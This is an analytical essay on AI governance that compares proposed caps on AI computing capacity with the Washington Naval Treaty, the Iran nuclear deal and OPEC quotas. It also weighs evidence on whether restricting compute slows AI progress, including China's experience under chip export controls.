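Critics have called Amodei's plan a cartel since the week he published it. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) describes it as a way to raise rivals' costs, in which Anthropic accepts a burden it can easily afford and then asks the government to impose it on everyone else. The newspaper also objects that Amodei doesn't explain how he concluded that a swarm of agents could take over the internet within six to twelve months. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, says a few companies with shared commercial interests shouldn't write the rules behind an antitrust waiver. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf agrees that the race is dangerous but notes that Anthropic was winning it when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down.

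Companies could profit from a slowdown even if they never discussed prices. If Anthropic halved its spending on research and internal computing, it would save about $3 billion every six months at the rate of early 2026. It can't safely do this alone, because customers would leave for a better model. If all its main rivals made the same cut, customers would have no better model to switch to, and subscribers would pay the same price for slower progress, which is essentially the plaintiffs' complaint.

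The reply is that Amodei is asking for substantial outside control. According to thezvi, he says nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. He also wants states to be free to pass stricter laws and AI companies to remain liable for harm they carelessly cause, even if they obeyed the regulations. Companies seeking protection from the law don't usually ask for that. The danger he describes could also be real even if Anthropic would benefit from the remedy.

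Both sides could be right, since a rule can reduce a real danger and still protect the companies that proposed it. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse, but they still want properly structured safety talks. An exemption would be much harder to abuse if officials attended the meetings, the companies published their agreements, and small developers could take part. It could expire after a year and exclude any discussion of prices, customers or data center construction. The government should also decide when a pause ends, because the companies might earn more while it lasts.

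## Lessons from naval, nuclear and oil limits

Governments have agreed to limit capacity before. Three cases are useful for AI: the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the Iran nuclear deal of 2015, and the oil quotas of OPEC, the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries. Four questions help to compare them:

- Could the parties count the capped thing?
- Did the count measure what they cared about?
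- Could they switch to something the cap left out?
- Did each party gain more by staying than by cheating or leaving?

### Battleships by ratio

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were about to begin an expensive naval race. According to *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (Goldstein and Maurer, 1994), the United States was building seven battleships and six battle cruisers. Japan planned a fleet of eight of each, and Britain expected to build at least eight new ships to keep up. In November 1921, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by offering to stop building and to scrap some ships if the others did the same.

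*Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), in Foreign Relations of the United States, gives the text of the treaty that followed. The United States and Britain could each have 525,000 tons of battleships and battle cruisers, Japan 315,000 (a 5:5:3 ratio), and France and Italy 175,000 each. No new ship could be larger than 35,000 tons or carry guns wider than 16 inches, and with a few exceptions, none of the five countries could start building one for ten years.

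These ships were easy to count because each country kept between 10 and 22 of them, and a new one spent years in a shipyard, where it was hard to miss. The treaty therefore had no inspectors. Countries told each other when they began a ship, how large it would be and when they finished it. The treaty defined a ship's weight to include the crew, ammunition and food but not the fuel. Owners of surplus ships had to disable them within six months and finish scrapping them within 18. The treaty also barred countries from getting around the limits by building an oversized warship for a country outside it.

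The parties still bargained over individual ships. Japan insisted on keeping the *Mutsu*, a powerful new battleship that Hughes wanted it to scrap. In exchange, the United States finished two ships that were over 90% complete, and Britain got permission to build two new ones, according to Naval Gazing (2018), a naval history blog.

### The race moves to cruisers

The treaty also capped each country's total tonnage of aircraft carriers. It limited all other warships, such as cruisers, to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but didn't limit how many a country could build. Navies soon treated the maximum as the standard size. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Treaty Cruisers* (1931) credits the conference with creating the 10,000-ton, 8-inch-gun cruiser. France and Japan built cruisers and submarines partly to make up for their smaller battleship quotas. The United States and Japan modernized their old battleships,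 since the treaty let countries add up to 3,000 tons to each ship for protection against aircraft and submarines.

Britain wanted more cruisers than the United States because it had a worldwide empire to defend, and talks on cruiser limits failed in 1927. Three years later in London, Britain, the United States and Japan agreed on limits, but France and Italy refused to join that part of the treaty. NavWeaps' text of the *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* shows that the parties also extended the ban on starting new battleships through 1936.

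Japan had good reasons to accept the original treaty. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* explains that Japan's naval minister, Katō Tomosaburō, saw that the limits would shrink the American fleet too. The United States and Britain had also promised not to strengthen their bases in the western Pacific. But many Japanese officers resented the lower quota, and their influence grew after Japan seized Manchuria in 1931. In December 1934, Japan gave the required two years' notice of withdrawal, which under the treaty's rules ended the agreement for all five countries. In 1937 Japan began building the *Yamato*, a battleship nearly twice the treaty's size limit.

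The United States, Britain and France signed a weaker treaty in 1936, which limited the size of ships but not their number. They could ignore it if a country outside the treaty built something larger. Hall (1982), in *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936*, calls these exceptions "loopholes big enough to steam a battleship through" and concludes that the agreements of the later 1930s didn't change what anyone built.

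### What the naval treaty saved

Twelve of the large ships in the American program were roughly comparable to Britain's *Hood*, which weighed 41,200 tons. Together the twelve would have weighed about 490,000 tons, nearly as much as the treaty allowed the whole American battle fleet.

Scholars disagree about whether the United States would have finished the warships. The political scientist Bruce Berkowitz thinks the treaty may have been irrelevant because voters wouldn't have paid for a naval race. Goldstein and Maurer give good evidence against this. President Harding told a journalist before the conference that the United States would race if the others refused to agree, and the British government had reluctantly decided to compete. Hall is more skeptical of the whole system, partly because several navies stayed well below some of their limits for years, so those limits saved nothing.

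The treaty probably saved the three largest navies a lot of money on battleships for about 15 years. But according to Goldstein and Maurer, it also contributed to Britain and the United States rearming too slowly in the 1930s. The information it produced may have been valuable in itself. Hall thinks a separate 1935 agreement on the size of the German fleet may have helped Britain, because without it Britain might have spent on battleships the money it needed for aircraft.

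### Three limits on Iran

The Iran deal was much more precise. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the kind that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need 3–5%, and a bomb usually needs about 90%. Centrifuges raise the percentage by spinning uranium gas at very high speed. Engineers measure this enrichment work in separative work units (SWU).

The United States and five other powers wanted to lengthen Iran's breakout time, the time it would need to enrich enough uranium for one bomb, from two or three months to at least a year. Under their deal with Iran, it could enrich uranium with only 5,060 centrifuges of its oldest type for ten years, although it had nearly 20,000 centrifuges installed. For 15 years, it couldn't enrich uranium above 3.67% or keep more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium gas (about 203 kilograms of uranium).

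The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) assumes that one bomb takes roughly 25 kilograms of uranium-235. Making that much at 90% from natural uranium takes about 5,400 SWU. The permitted stock already contains about 900 SWU of finished work. If each centrifuge does 0.9 SWU a year, the rest takes

(5,400 − 900) ÷ (5,060 × 0.9) ≈ 1 year

The table shows what happens if Iran keeps two of the limits and breaks the third.

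| Centrifuges | Stock of enriched uranium | Time to one bomb's worth |
|---|---|---|
| 5,060 | 203 kg at 3.67% | 12 months |
| 20,000 | 203 kg at 3.67% | 3 months |
| 5,060 | 1,000 kg at 3.67% | 3 months |
| 5,060 | 203 kg at 20% | 17 days |

A real breakout would take somewhat longer, because technicians would have to reconnect the machines. But the table shows why a limit on centrifuges alone would have been weak. Most of the work of enriching uranium to bomb grade goes into the first few percent, so a country with a large stock of reactor fuel has already done most of it.

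The deal also restricted advanced centrifuges, which enrich uranium several times as fast as the old ones, to small-scale testing. IAEA inspectors used cameras and electronic seals, could visit the main enrichment site every day, and were to monitor the production of centrifuge parts for 20 years and uranium mining for 25. Iran could delay a visit to an undeclared site for up to 24 days. That is too short to hide a centrifuge hall completely, since uranium leaves traces, but it might be long enough to move documents or small equipment.

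### After the American withdrawal

The IAEA repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to the uranium limits. President Trump nevertheless withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018, objecting that the limits would expire and that it didn't cover missiles. He also restored sanctions. Iran's main reward for complying had been the right to sell its oil, and its exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day to less than half a million in a little over a year.

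Iran waited about a year before it broke the limits. It exceeded the stock limit in July 2019, and in 2021 it enriched uranium to 20% and then to 60%. It also cut back inspections. By June 2025, it had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which contained enough uranium-235 for ten bombs by the IAEA's measure. Israel and the United States bombed its enrichment sites that month, and inspectors lost track of the material.

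The centrifuge limit would have begun to expire around then anyway, as critics of the deal can fairly point out. But the stock and enrichment limits would have lasted about five years longer, and the table shows how much they mattered. The inspections and the arithmetic behind the limits worked, but the deal failed because one government could take away the other's reason to comply.

### Oil quotas

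OPEC began assigning formal production quotas in 1982. A member that restrains its output helps raise the price for everyone, but it earns more by selling extra oil at the higher price while the others hold back. The AI companies in the earlier example of a broken agreement have the same problem.

*The Emperor Has No Clothes* (Colgan, 2014) measures how often OPEC members exceeded their quotas. Jeff Colgan, a political scientist, compared the quotas with American government estimates of production, because members have a reason to misreport their own. From 1982 to 2009, OPEC as a whole was over its quota in 96% of months. Its nine principal members produced an average of 10% more than their quotas. The excess was 1.8 million barrels a day, more than Libya's entire output in 2009. Algeria exceeded its quota every month, and even Iran, which had the best record, did so in 72% of months. The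 economist James Smith put the average excess at only 4%, though for a different period.

Quotas can reduce output even when members cheat. The Council on Foreign Relations' *OPEC Paper Tiger* points out that OPEC can set a quota below the output it wants because it expects members to exceed it. If members would have produced 120 barrels without a quota, a quota of 100 that they exceed by 10% still cuts output by ten barrels.

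Colgan therefore ran other tests. Changes in quotas explained at most 1.8% of the month-to-month changes in production. New members' output kept growing about as fast as it had before they joined. OPEC members pump their reserves more slowly than other countries, but the difference is no longer statistically significant after accounting for factors such as reserve size and the risk to investors. Excluding Saudi Arabia, members produced 6.6% less than his model predicted. Even if OPEC caused that whole shortfall, its effect would be 2% of the world market. Colgan concedes that such tests can't prove OPEC has no effect, but the evidence for a strong effect is poor.

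### The producer that made up the difference

Saudi Arabia sustained the quotas for a few years by cutting its own output when other members exceeded their quotas. Suppose the quotas add up to 18 million barrels a day, of which 5 million are Saudi. If every other member produces 10% too much, that adds 1.3 million barrels. Saudi Arabia then has to cut its output to 3.7 million, 26% below its quota, to keep the total at 18 million.

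In practice, Saudi Arabia gave up even more. Its output fell from about 10 million barrels a day in 1981 to under 3 million in mid-1985. The government then stopped defending the price and competed for customers instead, and within months the price of oil fell by more than half. The *Handbook of OPEC and the Global Energy Order* describes this shift from defending quotas to protecting market share, and how Venezuela, a founding member, later exceeded its quota by nearly a million barrels a day and came close to leaving. Colgan finds weak evidence that Saudi Arabia still holds back production to influence the market, but it can do that without OPEC.

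High prices also encouraged drilling in places like Alaska and the North Sea, where the quotas didn't apply. By 2009, OPEC produced only 41% of the world's oil.

### The same questions for chips

| Capped thing | Could others count it? | Did the count measure what mattered? | What could replace it? | What did parties gain by staying? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battleships | Yes, without inspectors | Only part of naval power | Cruisers, submarines | Savings and a smaller rival fleet |
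| Iran's centrifuges | Yes, at known sites | Yes, together with the other two limits | Secret sites, better centrifuges | Oil sales, until 2018 |
| OPEC oil | Roughly | Yes, for members' share of supply | Oil from other countries | Higher prices, but cheating paid more |
| AI chips | Yes at large sites, less well at small ones | Less each year | Better methods, existing models | Less danger, but perhaps also less profit |

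Chips are much harder to count than battleships, since there are millions of them and a few servers fit in a van. Iran's centrifuges are a closer comparison. Inspectors also watched the workshops that made centrifuge parts, because they couldn't rely on searching a whole country for hidden machines. Inspectors could likewise watch the few factories that make advanced chips. Scher and Thiergart add that export controls can make monitoring easier by concentrating chips in fewer countries, so fewer governments have to cooperate.

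### How much compute is a bomb's worth?

The Iran negotiators chose the warning time they wanted and worked backward to the limits. Negotiators of a chip treaty could do the same. If they wanted a year's warning of a 10²⁴ FLOP training run, they would have to limit unmonitored clusters to about 64 H100s at the chip speed assumed earlier, which is the size the draft treaty's critic suggested. If they wanted a year's warning of a run like Grok 4's, the limit could be about 32,000.

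Inspectors know roughly how much uranium a bomb needs because physics sets the amount, and no new method could cut it to a tenth. The amount of computing needed to create a dangerous AI system is unknown, and it falls as methods improve.

Existing models are a bit like enriched uranium, because much of the work is already done. Someone who starts from a downloaded model can skip most of the computation needed to build one, so the draft AI treaty sets a separate, lower limit on further training. A government can hand over uranium, as Iran did in 2015 when it shipped about 11 tonnes of its stock to Russia, but nobody can collect every copy of DeepSeek-R1.

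### Yearly improvement

The agreements on ships and centrifuges could keep the same limits for ten years or more because the technology improved slowly or the agreement restricted better versions. A 1936 battleship was better than a 1922 one, but a navy still needed about as many.

If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling by a factor of three each year, a ten-year limit on computing capacity loosens by a factor of

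3¹⁰ ≈ 59,000

The rate may well slow before then, but even three years at this pace would make the limit 27 times looser. Counting in H100-equivalents accounts for faster chips, much as the Iran deal restricted advanced centrifuges separately, but it doesn't account for better software. Iran had to build and install better centrifuges before it could benefit from them, which gave inspectors something to see, whereas a better training method can be installed on every existing chip in an afternoon.

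The naval treaty also suggests how developers would respond to a limit on training runs. Just as navies built ships up to the 10,000-ton maximum, companies would probably train many models slightly below the limit. They would also put more effort into activities the limit didn't cover, such as using existing models as research agents.

### Civilian use and cheating

Battleships have no civilian use, so few people outside the navies and shipyards objected when governments scrapped them. Chips, like oil, do have civilian uses, so a limit on their total supply would raise prices for ordinary users too. It would also reward countries outside the agreement for building their own chip factories, much as OPEC's high prices rewarded drilling elsewhere.

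Cheating is a bigger problem for limits on chips than for limits on oil. The oil price depends on total supply, so Saudi Arabia could offset other members' extra barrels by pumping less. The danger from a training run depends mainly on that run. If one company secretly uses 100,000 chips to build a dangerous model, a rival can't remove the danger by switching off 100,000 of its own. An AI agreement therefore can't rely on a large member to make up for others' cheating, as OPEC's quotas did for a few years, and it can't tolerate cheating in 96% of months. The exception is an agreement that only tries to reduce total harms, such as electricity use.

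### Who would stay

Treaty limits saved the naval powers money and the nuclear deal let Iran sell oil, but the main benefit of an AI agreement would be a lower risk of disaster. A government that thinks the risk is small would see little gain in that, and even one that thinks it is large may hope to cheat while others comply. Scher and colleagues suggest offering reluctant countries security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. But a new president could withdraw these offers, as with sanctions relief for Iran.

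The agreement would also need more members over time. Hall blames the naval system's collapse partly on its failure to cover every important country and type of ship. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. They think the next country would catch up within a couple of years if the United States and China both paused without restraining anyone else. The naval treaty lasted more than 14 years with five members, but no sixth country could have built a first-rate battle fleet within two years.

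### Writers who compare AI with nuclear weapons

In 2023, three of OpenAI's leaders, including Sam Altman, wrote that the world would probably need something like the IAEA for superintelligence, to inspect projects above some level of capability or compute. Mauricio Baker reviewed nuclear inspections the same year in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* and concluded that, with enough preparation, checking how AI chips are used might be about as difficult as the problems nuclear inspectors had already solved.

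Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis of the think tank Chatham House took the opposite view in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*. There are good arguments for their position. Private companies lead AI development, the technology has thousands of ordinary uses, and governments don't agree on how dangerous it is. A model is also just a file, and inspectors have no equivalent of a radiation detector for finding one.

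The two sides are partly talking about different things. Inspectors can count large clusters, even though they can't count every AI model, and Baker's argument mostly concerns development that needs thousands of specialized chips. The nuclear comparison is useful as long as dangerous systems need that many chips, but if a few dozen become enough, it will stop being useful no matter how good the inspectors are.

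Baker also recommends building an incomplete inspection system early and closing its gaps once governments have the will. This is roughly what happened in Iran, where the IAEA had inspected declared sites for about four decades before the 2015 deal, so it already had trained staff, legal agreements and records to compare. No international agency has yet inspected an AI data center to count its chips.

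## Whether less computing capacity slows AI

Counting chips is worthwhile only if having fewer of them slows AI. It surely does to some extent, because frontier models need so many. How much is much less certain, because better methods can let developers do the same work with fewer chips, and AI systems may soon find many of those methods themselves.

### Four routes from chips to capability

The most obvious use of more compute is a larger training run. Models with more parameters, trained on more data, usually perform better, and the improvement is regular enough that researchers can describe it with formulas called scaling laws. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* recounts the computer scientist Rich Sutton's observation that simple methods using a lot of compute have repeatedly beaten systems that people programmed with their own knowledge.

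Companies also use compute for experiments, which help researchers decide what to put into the next big training run. OpenAI used most of its compute for experiments in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*.

AI agents now do part of this research, and they need chips to run. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that once AI systems reach expert level at about today's running costs, one frontier developer's current compute could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Frontier companies employ only thousands of human researchers. Finally, companies also use chips to serve customers, and the revenue pays for more chips. The table shows how each kind of restraint affects these four routes.

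| Restraint | Training runs | Experiments | AI researchers | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty cap | Stops large ones | Limits their size | Little effect | Fewer new products |
| National pause | Stops large ones | Stops those on advanced models | Existing models only | Fewer new products |
| Customer quota | Less compute | Less compute | Less compute | More to sell |
| Waiting period for new models | No direct effect | No direct effect | Older models only | Little effect |
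| Rationed licenses, moratoriums, taxes, credit limits | Slower growth | Slower growth | Slower growth | Slower growth |

### Evidence that compute matters

In 2024, Meta released eight Llama 3 language models of very different sizes within eight months. Methods hardly changed in that time, so the differences between the models mostly reflect compute. tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* uses those differences to predict how much better GPT-4.5 should be than GPT-4, given that GPT-4.5 had ten times as much pre-training compute. GPT-4.5 did at least as well as predicted.

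*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) examines what would happen to AI capability if compute grew more slowly. It measures capability by METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that an AI agent completes with a 50% success rate. From 2019 to 2025 the time horizon doubled about every seven months, which means it grew 3.3-fold a year. OpenAI's total research compute grew at nearly the same rate.

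Their model says that

growth in time horizon = 0.454 × (growth in training compute + growth in the efficiency of methods)

with all growth in logarithms. Ten times the training compute with unchanged methods therefore makes the time horizon 10^0.454, or about 2.8, times as long. The researchers also assume that better methods come from experiments, and that compute limits the experiments. Both terms in the brackets then depend on compute, so if compute growth halves, growth in the time horizon also halves.

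The formula was checked against models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. One slope fitted both families well, explaining 91% of the variation between sizes, or 95% after adjusting for how efficiently the developers had used their compute. The fit is encouraging, but it covers only two families, and the curve flattened a little at the top.

The researchers then applied the model to OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows after about 2028. The model projects that AI will complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continued. At 80% reliability, the delay for month-long tasks is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because a larger share of the progress toward them falls in the slow period. If the flattening in the data is real, the delays are longer, with week-long tasks delayed by seven years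 instead of two.

With human researchers added to the model, halving compute growth still cuts growth in the time horizon by about 45%, instead of 50%. But the model explicitly excludes the possibility that AI researchers find better methods without more compute, a possibility that worries many supporters of a slowdown. METR's paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), predicts that limits on compute would slow the trend only somewhat, because companies would partly compensate by investing more in methods.

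### Three times a year or sixty?

The earlier calculations assumed that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, an estimate from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI. Newer estimates are mostly higher. Ho reviews them in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* and gives a best guess of tenfold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16-fold or 60-fold, depending on how it averages its results, and gives 20-fold as its final guess.

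| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly fall in compute needed | Uncertainty range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Efficiency implied by time horizons | 3.5-fold | 2 to 40 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Mostly pre-training | 6-fold | 2 to 50 |
| Epoch AI, Ho's best guess | All training | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |
| MIRI, overall guess | Catching up with existing models | 20-fold | 2 to 200 |

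Part of the disagreement is about which kind of progress to measure. MIRI measures catch-up progress, which is how quickly the computing needed to train a model to an existing level of capability falls. Frontier progress is the improvement that better methods bring to the best models. Catching up is usually easier because a follower knows that the goal is reachable and can use distillation, which means training on a stronger model's answers.

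MIRI's results are also very noisy, ranging from a twofold yearly fall to a 30,000-fold one across capability levels. One commenter on the *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* post blamed two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, for the high average. The author removed both and still got 44-fold by one method and 16-fold by the other. The commenter still distrusted the method, but predicted that the compute needed to match one DeepSeek model would fall 13-fold in a year, from 3.8×10²⁴ FLOP to about 3×10²³. So the two mostly disagree about how much to trust the method, and both expect catch-up progress well above threefold.

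A higher rate makes fixed thresholds much weaker. At tenfold a year, a training run allowed under the Sanders bill could match Grok 4 by early 2027, two years sooner than at threefold a year.

Ho suspects that much of the gain comes from better training data, including distillation. An early distilled model, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the original model's performance with about 3% of the training compute. But someone had to train the original first. If a treaty stopped all larger models, smaller ones could keep improving only until distillation from the existing large ones had little more to add. The fastest catch-up rates might therefore not last under a cap.

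### A smaller run for GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. It was better than GPT-4.5 at many useful tasks, though its final training run probably used less compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to new methods of post-training, the stage after pre-training in which a model learns skills such as reasoning through a problem.

In Epoch AI's illustration, GPT-4.5 cost about $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. With the new methods, $2 million of post-training could give the same performance after only $20 million of pre-training, which would cut the total from $202 million to $22 million, or by 89%. A threshold that counted only the final run would have treated the better model as less of a concern.

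But OpenAI didn't manage this with less compute overall. Its spending on research compute, including experiments, was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. If each dollar bought 40% more computing in 2025, its research compute would have grown about 2.5-fold.

Time horizons grew much faster than that. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) found a doubling every 89 days since 2024, or about 17-fold a year. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, June 2026) reports a slower doubling, every four months, but even that is eightfold a year. So the strict link between compute and time horizon that Whitfill and colleagues found up to 2025 doesn't fit the most recent progress very well. Reasoning methods may have given a one-time boost, in which case the old link could return, or they may have changed the link permanently.

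### What strict caps would have allowed

A cap on compute might also slow the discovery of better methods. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) tested this by estimating the compute behind the papers that introduced each of 36 innovations used to pre-train Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, then counting how many would have been possible under various caps.

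About half of the innovations could still have been developed under a cap of eight H100s, half the size of the cluster that the MIRI treaty would allow without monitoring. The same was true of a limit on total operations equal to the number used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model. The experiments in the paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, took about 4×10¹⁹ FLOP. At the chip speed assumed earlier, one H100 could do that in 22 hours. Nine of the 36 innovations needed hardly any operations because they were faster ways to do the same mathematics, though some of the nine had to run on many chips at once.

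The survival rate could be too high, because Barnett counted only published experiments and so missed failed attempts, follow-up tests at larger scale and secret work at the leading companies. It could also be too low, because the researchers had no reason to save compute. Under a cap, they would have run smaller experiments and stopped the unpromising ones sooner.

Developing an innovation also takes more compute than it used to. Among innovations that needed a significant amount, the total operations used in development rose 2.5-fold a year. If this continues, the typical innovation of 2028 will take 10²⁴ FLOP and about 1,000 H100s to develop. Sixteen H100s would take four years to perform that many operations, so a tight cap would obstruct research more in 2028 than it would have in 2020. Barnett, who works at MIRI, concludes that caps must be combined with other measures, and the MIRI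 treaty accordingly adds a research ban.

### Whether better methods need more chips

Some innovations help large models far more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares Transformers with LSTMs, an older design. At 10¹⁵ FLOP, a modern Transformer is about six times as efficient as an LSTM. At 3×10¹⁶ FLOP, it is 26 times as efficient. If the trend continues to 10²³ FLOP, it will be more than 20,000 times as efficient. Most of that gain comes from two changes, the switch to Transformers and a better balance between model size and training data.

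If this is typical, some of what looks like steady invention comes from a few old ideas that help more as training runs get bigger. A limit on the size of training runs would then slow measured progress in methods too. But the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the 20,000 figure depends on extrapolating across five orders of magnitude.

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), based on a literature review and small tests, also finds that the most important innovations tend to work best at large scale. But it identifies other innovations that help at any scale, which researchers with few chips could develop. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, which describes the same work, concludes that explosive progress from software alone would be harder to achieve than it might seem.

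Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily research labor can replace research compute. If it is above 1, a company can make up for scarce chips fairly well with more or better researchers. If it is zero, more researchers don't help without more chips.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They looked at how much more compute per employee the companies used in response to chips becoming much cheaper relative to salaries. Their basic model gives an elasticity of 2.58. A second model counts experiments close in size to the largest AI models, and these experiments get more expensive as the AI models grow. It gives an elasticity of −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in theory, but this estimate is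 statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Suppose compute and labor matter equally at first, and a company multiplies its research labor by ten without adding chips. Its effective research effort grows 4.6-fold if the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor is 2.58, and not at all if it is zero. If AI agents provided the extra labor, a freeze on new chips would be a fairly weak restraint in the first case and a very strong one in the second.

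The data can't show which is right. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 yearly observations and, lacking better figures, assumed that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute. In the second model, this assumption makes the number of large experiments constant, so the estimate near zero may be weak evidence about real research. They acknowledge that it could be badly wrong.

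Chan and colleagues also call the evidence on compute mixed. They think progress driven by software alone could speed up dramatically if small experiments predict large ones well, but not if experiments have to grow in proportion to frontier models. Their other main uncertainty is the returns to research effort, a number that equals 1 if doubling all the research ever done also doubles the efficiency of methods. If it is above 1 and AI does all the research, each improvement comes faster than the last. Existing estimates for three subfields of AI range from 1.2 to 1.9. If the returns stayed that high and nothing else slowed progress, it would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

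Ho doubts that this will happen, because such estimates attribute to research effort gains that came partly from larger training runs, but he doesn't rule out an explosion. A restraint that only stops the growth of computing capacity might therefore not prevent one if AI research were fully automated, since existing chips could already run a huge number of AI researchers.

### Cutting compute growth from fourfold to twofold

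Effective compute is compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that use it. Suppose training compute grows fourfold a year and methods become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows 12-fold. If a restraint cuts compute growth to twofold, effective compute grows sixfold.

That looks like a 50% slowdown, but capability tends to rise by similar steps each time effective compute is multiplied by the same amount, so logarithms are a better measure:

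1 − ln 6 ÷ ln 12 = 1 − 1.79 ÷ 2.48 ≈ 28%

A thousandfold increase in effective compute then takes 3.9 years instead of 2.8, a delay of 13 months. The table adds other assumptions about methods and converts effective compute into time horizons with the formula from Whitfill and colleagues.

| Compute growth per year | Improvement in methods | Effective growth | Slowdown | Time horizon doubles every |
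|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 3-fold | 12-fold | None | 7.4 months |
| 2-fold | 3-fold | 6-fold | 28% | 10.2 months |
| 2-fold | 1.7-fold | 3.5-fold | 50% | 14.7 months |
| 2-fold | 6-fold | 12-fold | None | 7.4 months |
| None | 3-fold | 3-fold | 56% | 16.7 months |

In the third row, methods depend entirely on compute for experiments, so progress in methods slows as well. In the fourth, AI researchers double the yearly improvement in methods, which cancels out the restraint. In the last row, compute is completely frozen, and progress continues at 44% of its old speed. If methods already improve tenfold a year, as Ho guesses, halving compute growth slows progress by only 19%.

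A realistic restraint on compute could therefore slow AI progress by between almost nothing and about half. That may be enough for a slowdown of a year or two, but it would be a poor way to hold AI at a fixed level of capability.

### China with fewer chips

American export controls have limited China's access to advanced chips for several years, so China is the closest case to a real experiment on whether less computing capacity slows AI. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China, but China's best models are only about six and a half months behind America's.

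Other estimates of the gap vary:

| Source | Gap | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 3–6 months | Its own paper on DeepSeek V4 |
| CAISI, a US government testing center | 8 months | Tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 |
| Epoch AI | 6–7 months | Z.ai's GLM 5.3 against Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Stanford's AI Index | Effectively closed | Model performance, 2026 edition |

The DeepSeek figure appears in CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, and the Stanford figure appears in the State of AI Report. The Epoch AI comparison is the most recent. Ahmed (2026) cites it in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* and reports in late November that the gap could widen to nine months. Developers can tune models to do well on public tests, so the larger gap in CAISI's tests may be more accurate than the Stanford result.

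At first sight, a 16-fold disadvantage that costs half a year suggests that chips don't matter much. But compute matters on a logarithmic scale. If effective compute grows 12-fold a year and both countries have equally good methods, a 16-fold disadvantage puts China

ln 16 ÷ ln 12 ≈ 1.1 years

behind, or about 13 months. That is close to ChinaTalk's estimate of 13–14 months without copying. The match is partly luck, because a country's total isn't the compute of its best developer, but a gap of about a year is what one would expect if compute mattered a lot and copying made up the rest.

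ChinaTalk compares copying to a cyclist riding behind the leader to avoid the wind. Chinese companies can distill American models, buy the same training data for less, read about methods that work, or steal secrets. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times) reports that Anthropic said in September it had seen nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude linked to suspected distillation. Moonshot, one of the companies Anthropic named, has denied that its Kimi K3 model owes its performance to distillation. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that federal agencies accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, but that analysts also see other explanations for the companies' progress.

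Chinese companies also got chips despite the controls. Chips rented abroad provide nearly a quarter of China's AI compute, and smuggled ones another fifth, according to figures from IFP in Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are also thought to have large stockpiles of Nvidia chips. The experiment therefore tested only a partial shortage, and the stockpiles delayed some of its effect. Nobody can observe how Chinese AI would have developed without the controls, and Chinese companies differ from American ones in more than their access to chips. The six leading Chinese companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, so they couldn't have bought as many chips even without the controls.

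### A harder test since November

The November rule on rented chips worsens the shortage. Losing all its rented and smuggled chips would leave China with slightly more than half its current compute and, by the same formula, put it about three more months behind. This fits the nine-month gap Ahmed mentions, although individual companies differ widely from the average.

Moonshot rents most of its chips abroad. People familiar with the company told Reuters that its major releases usually come six months apart, but could take 12 months or more if it lost all overseas access. They also said its next flagship model might not appear until mid-2027. Tencent's president has said that its model training will slow. Large technology companies can draw on their stockpiles, but Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai have no other profitable business to pay for scarce chips.

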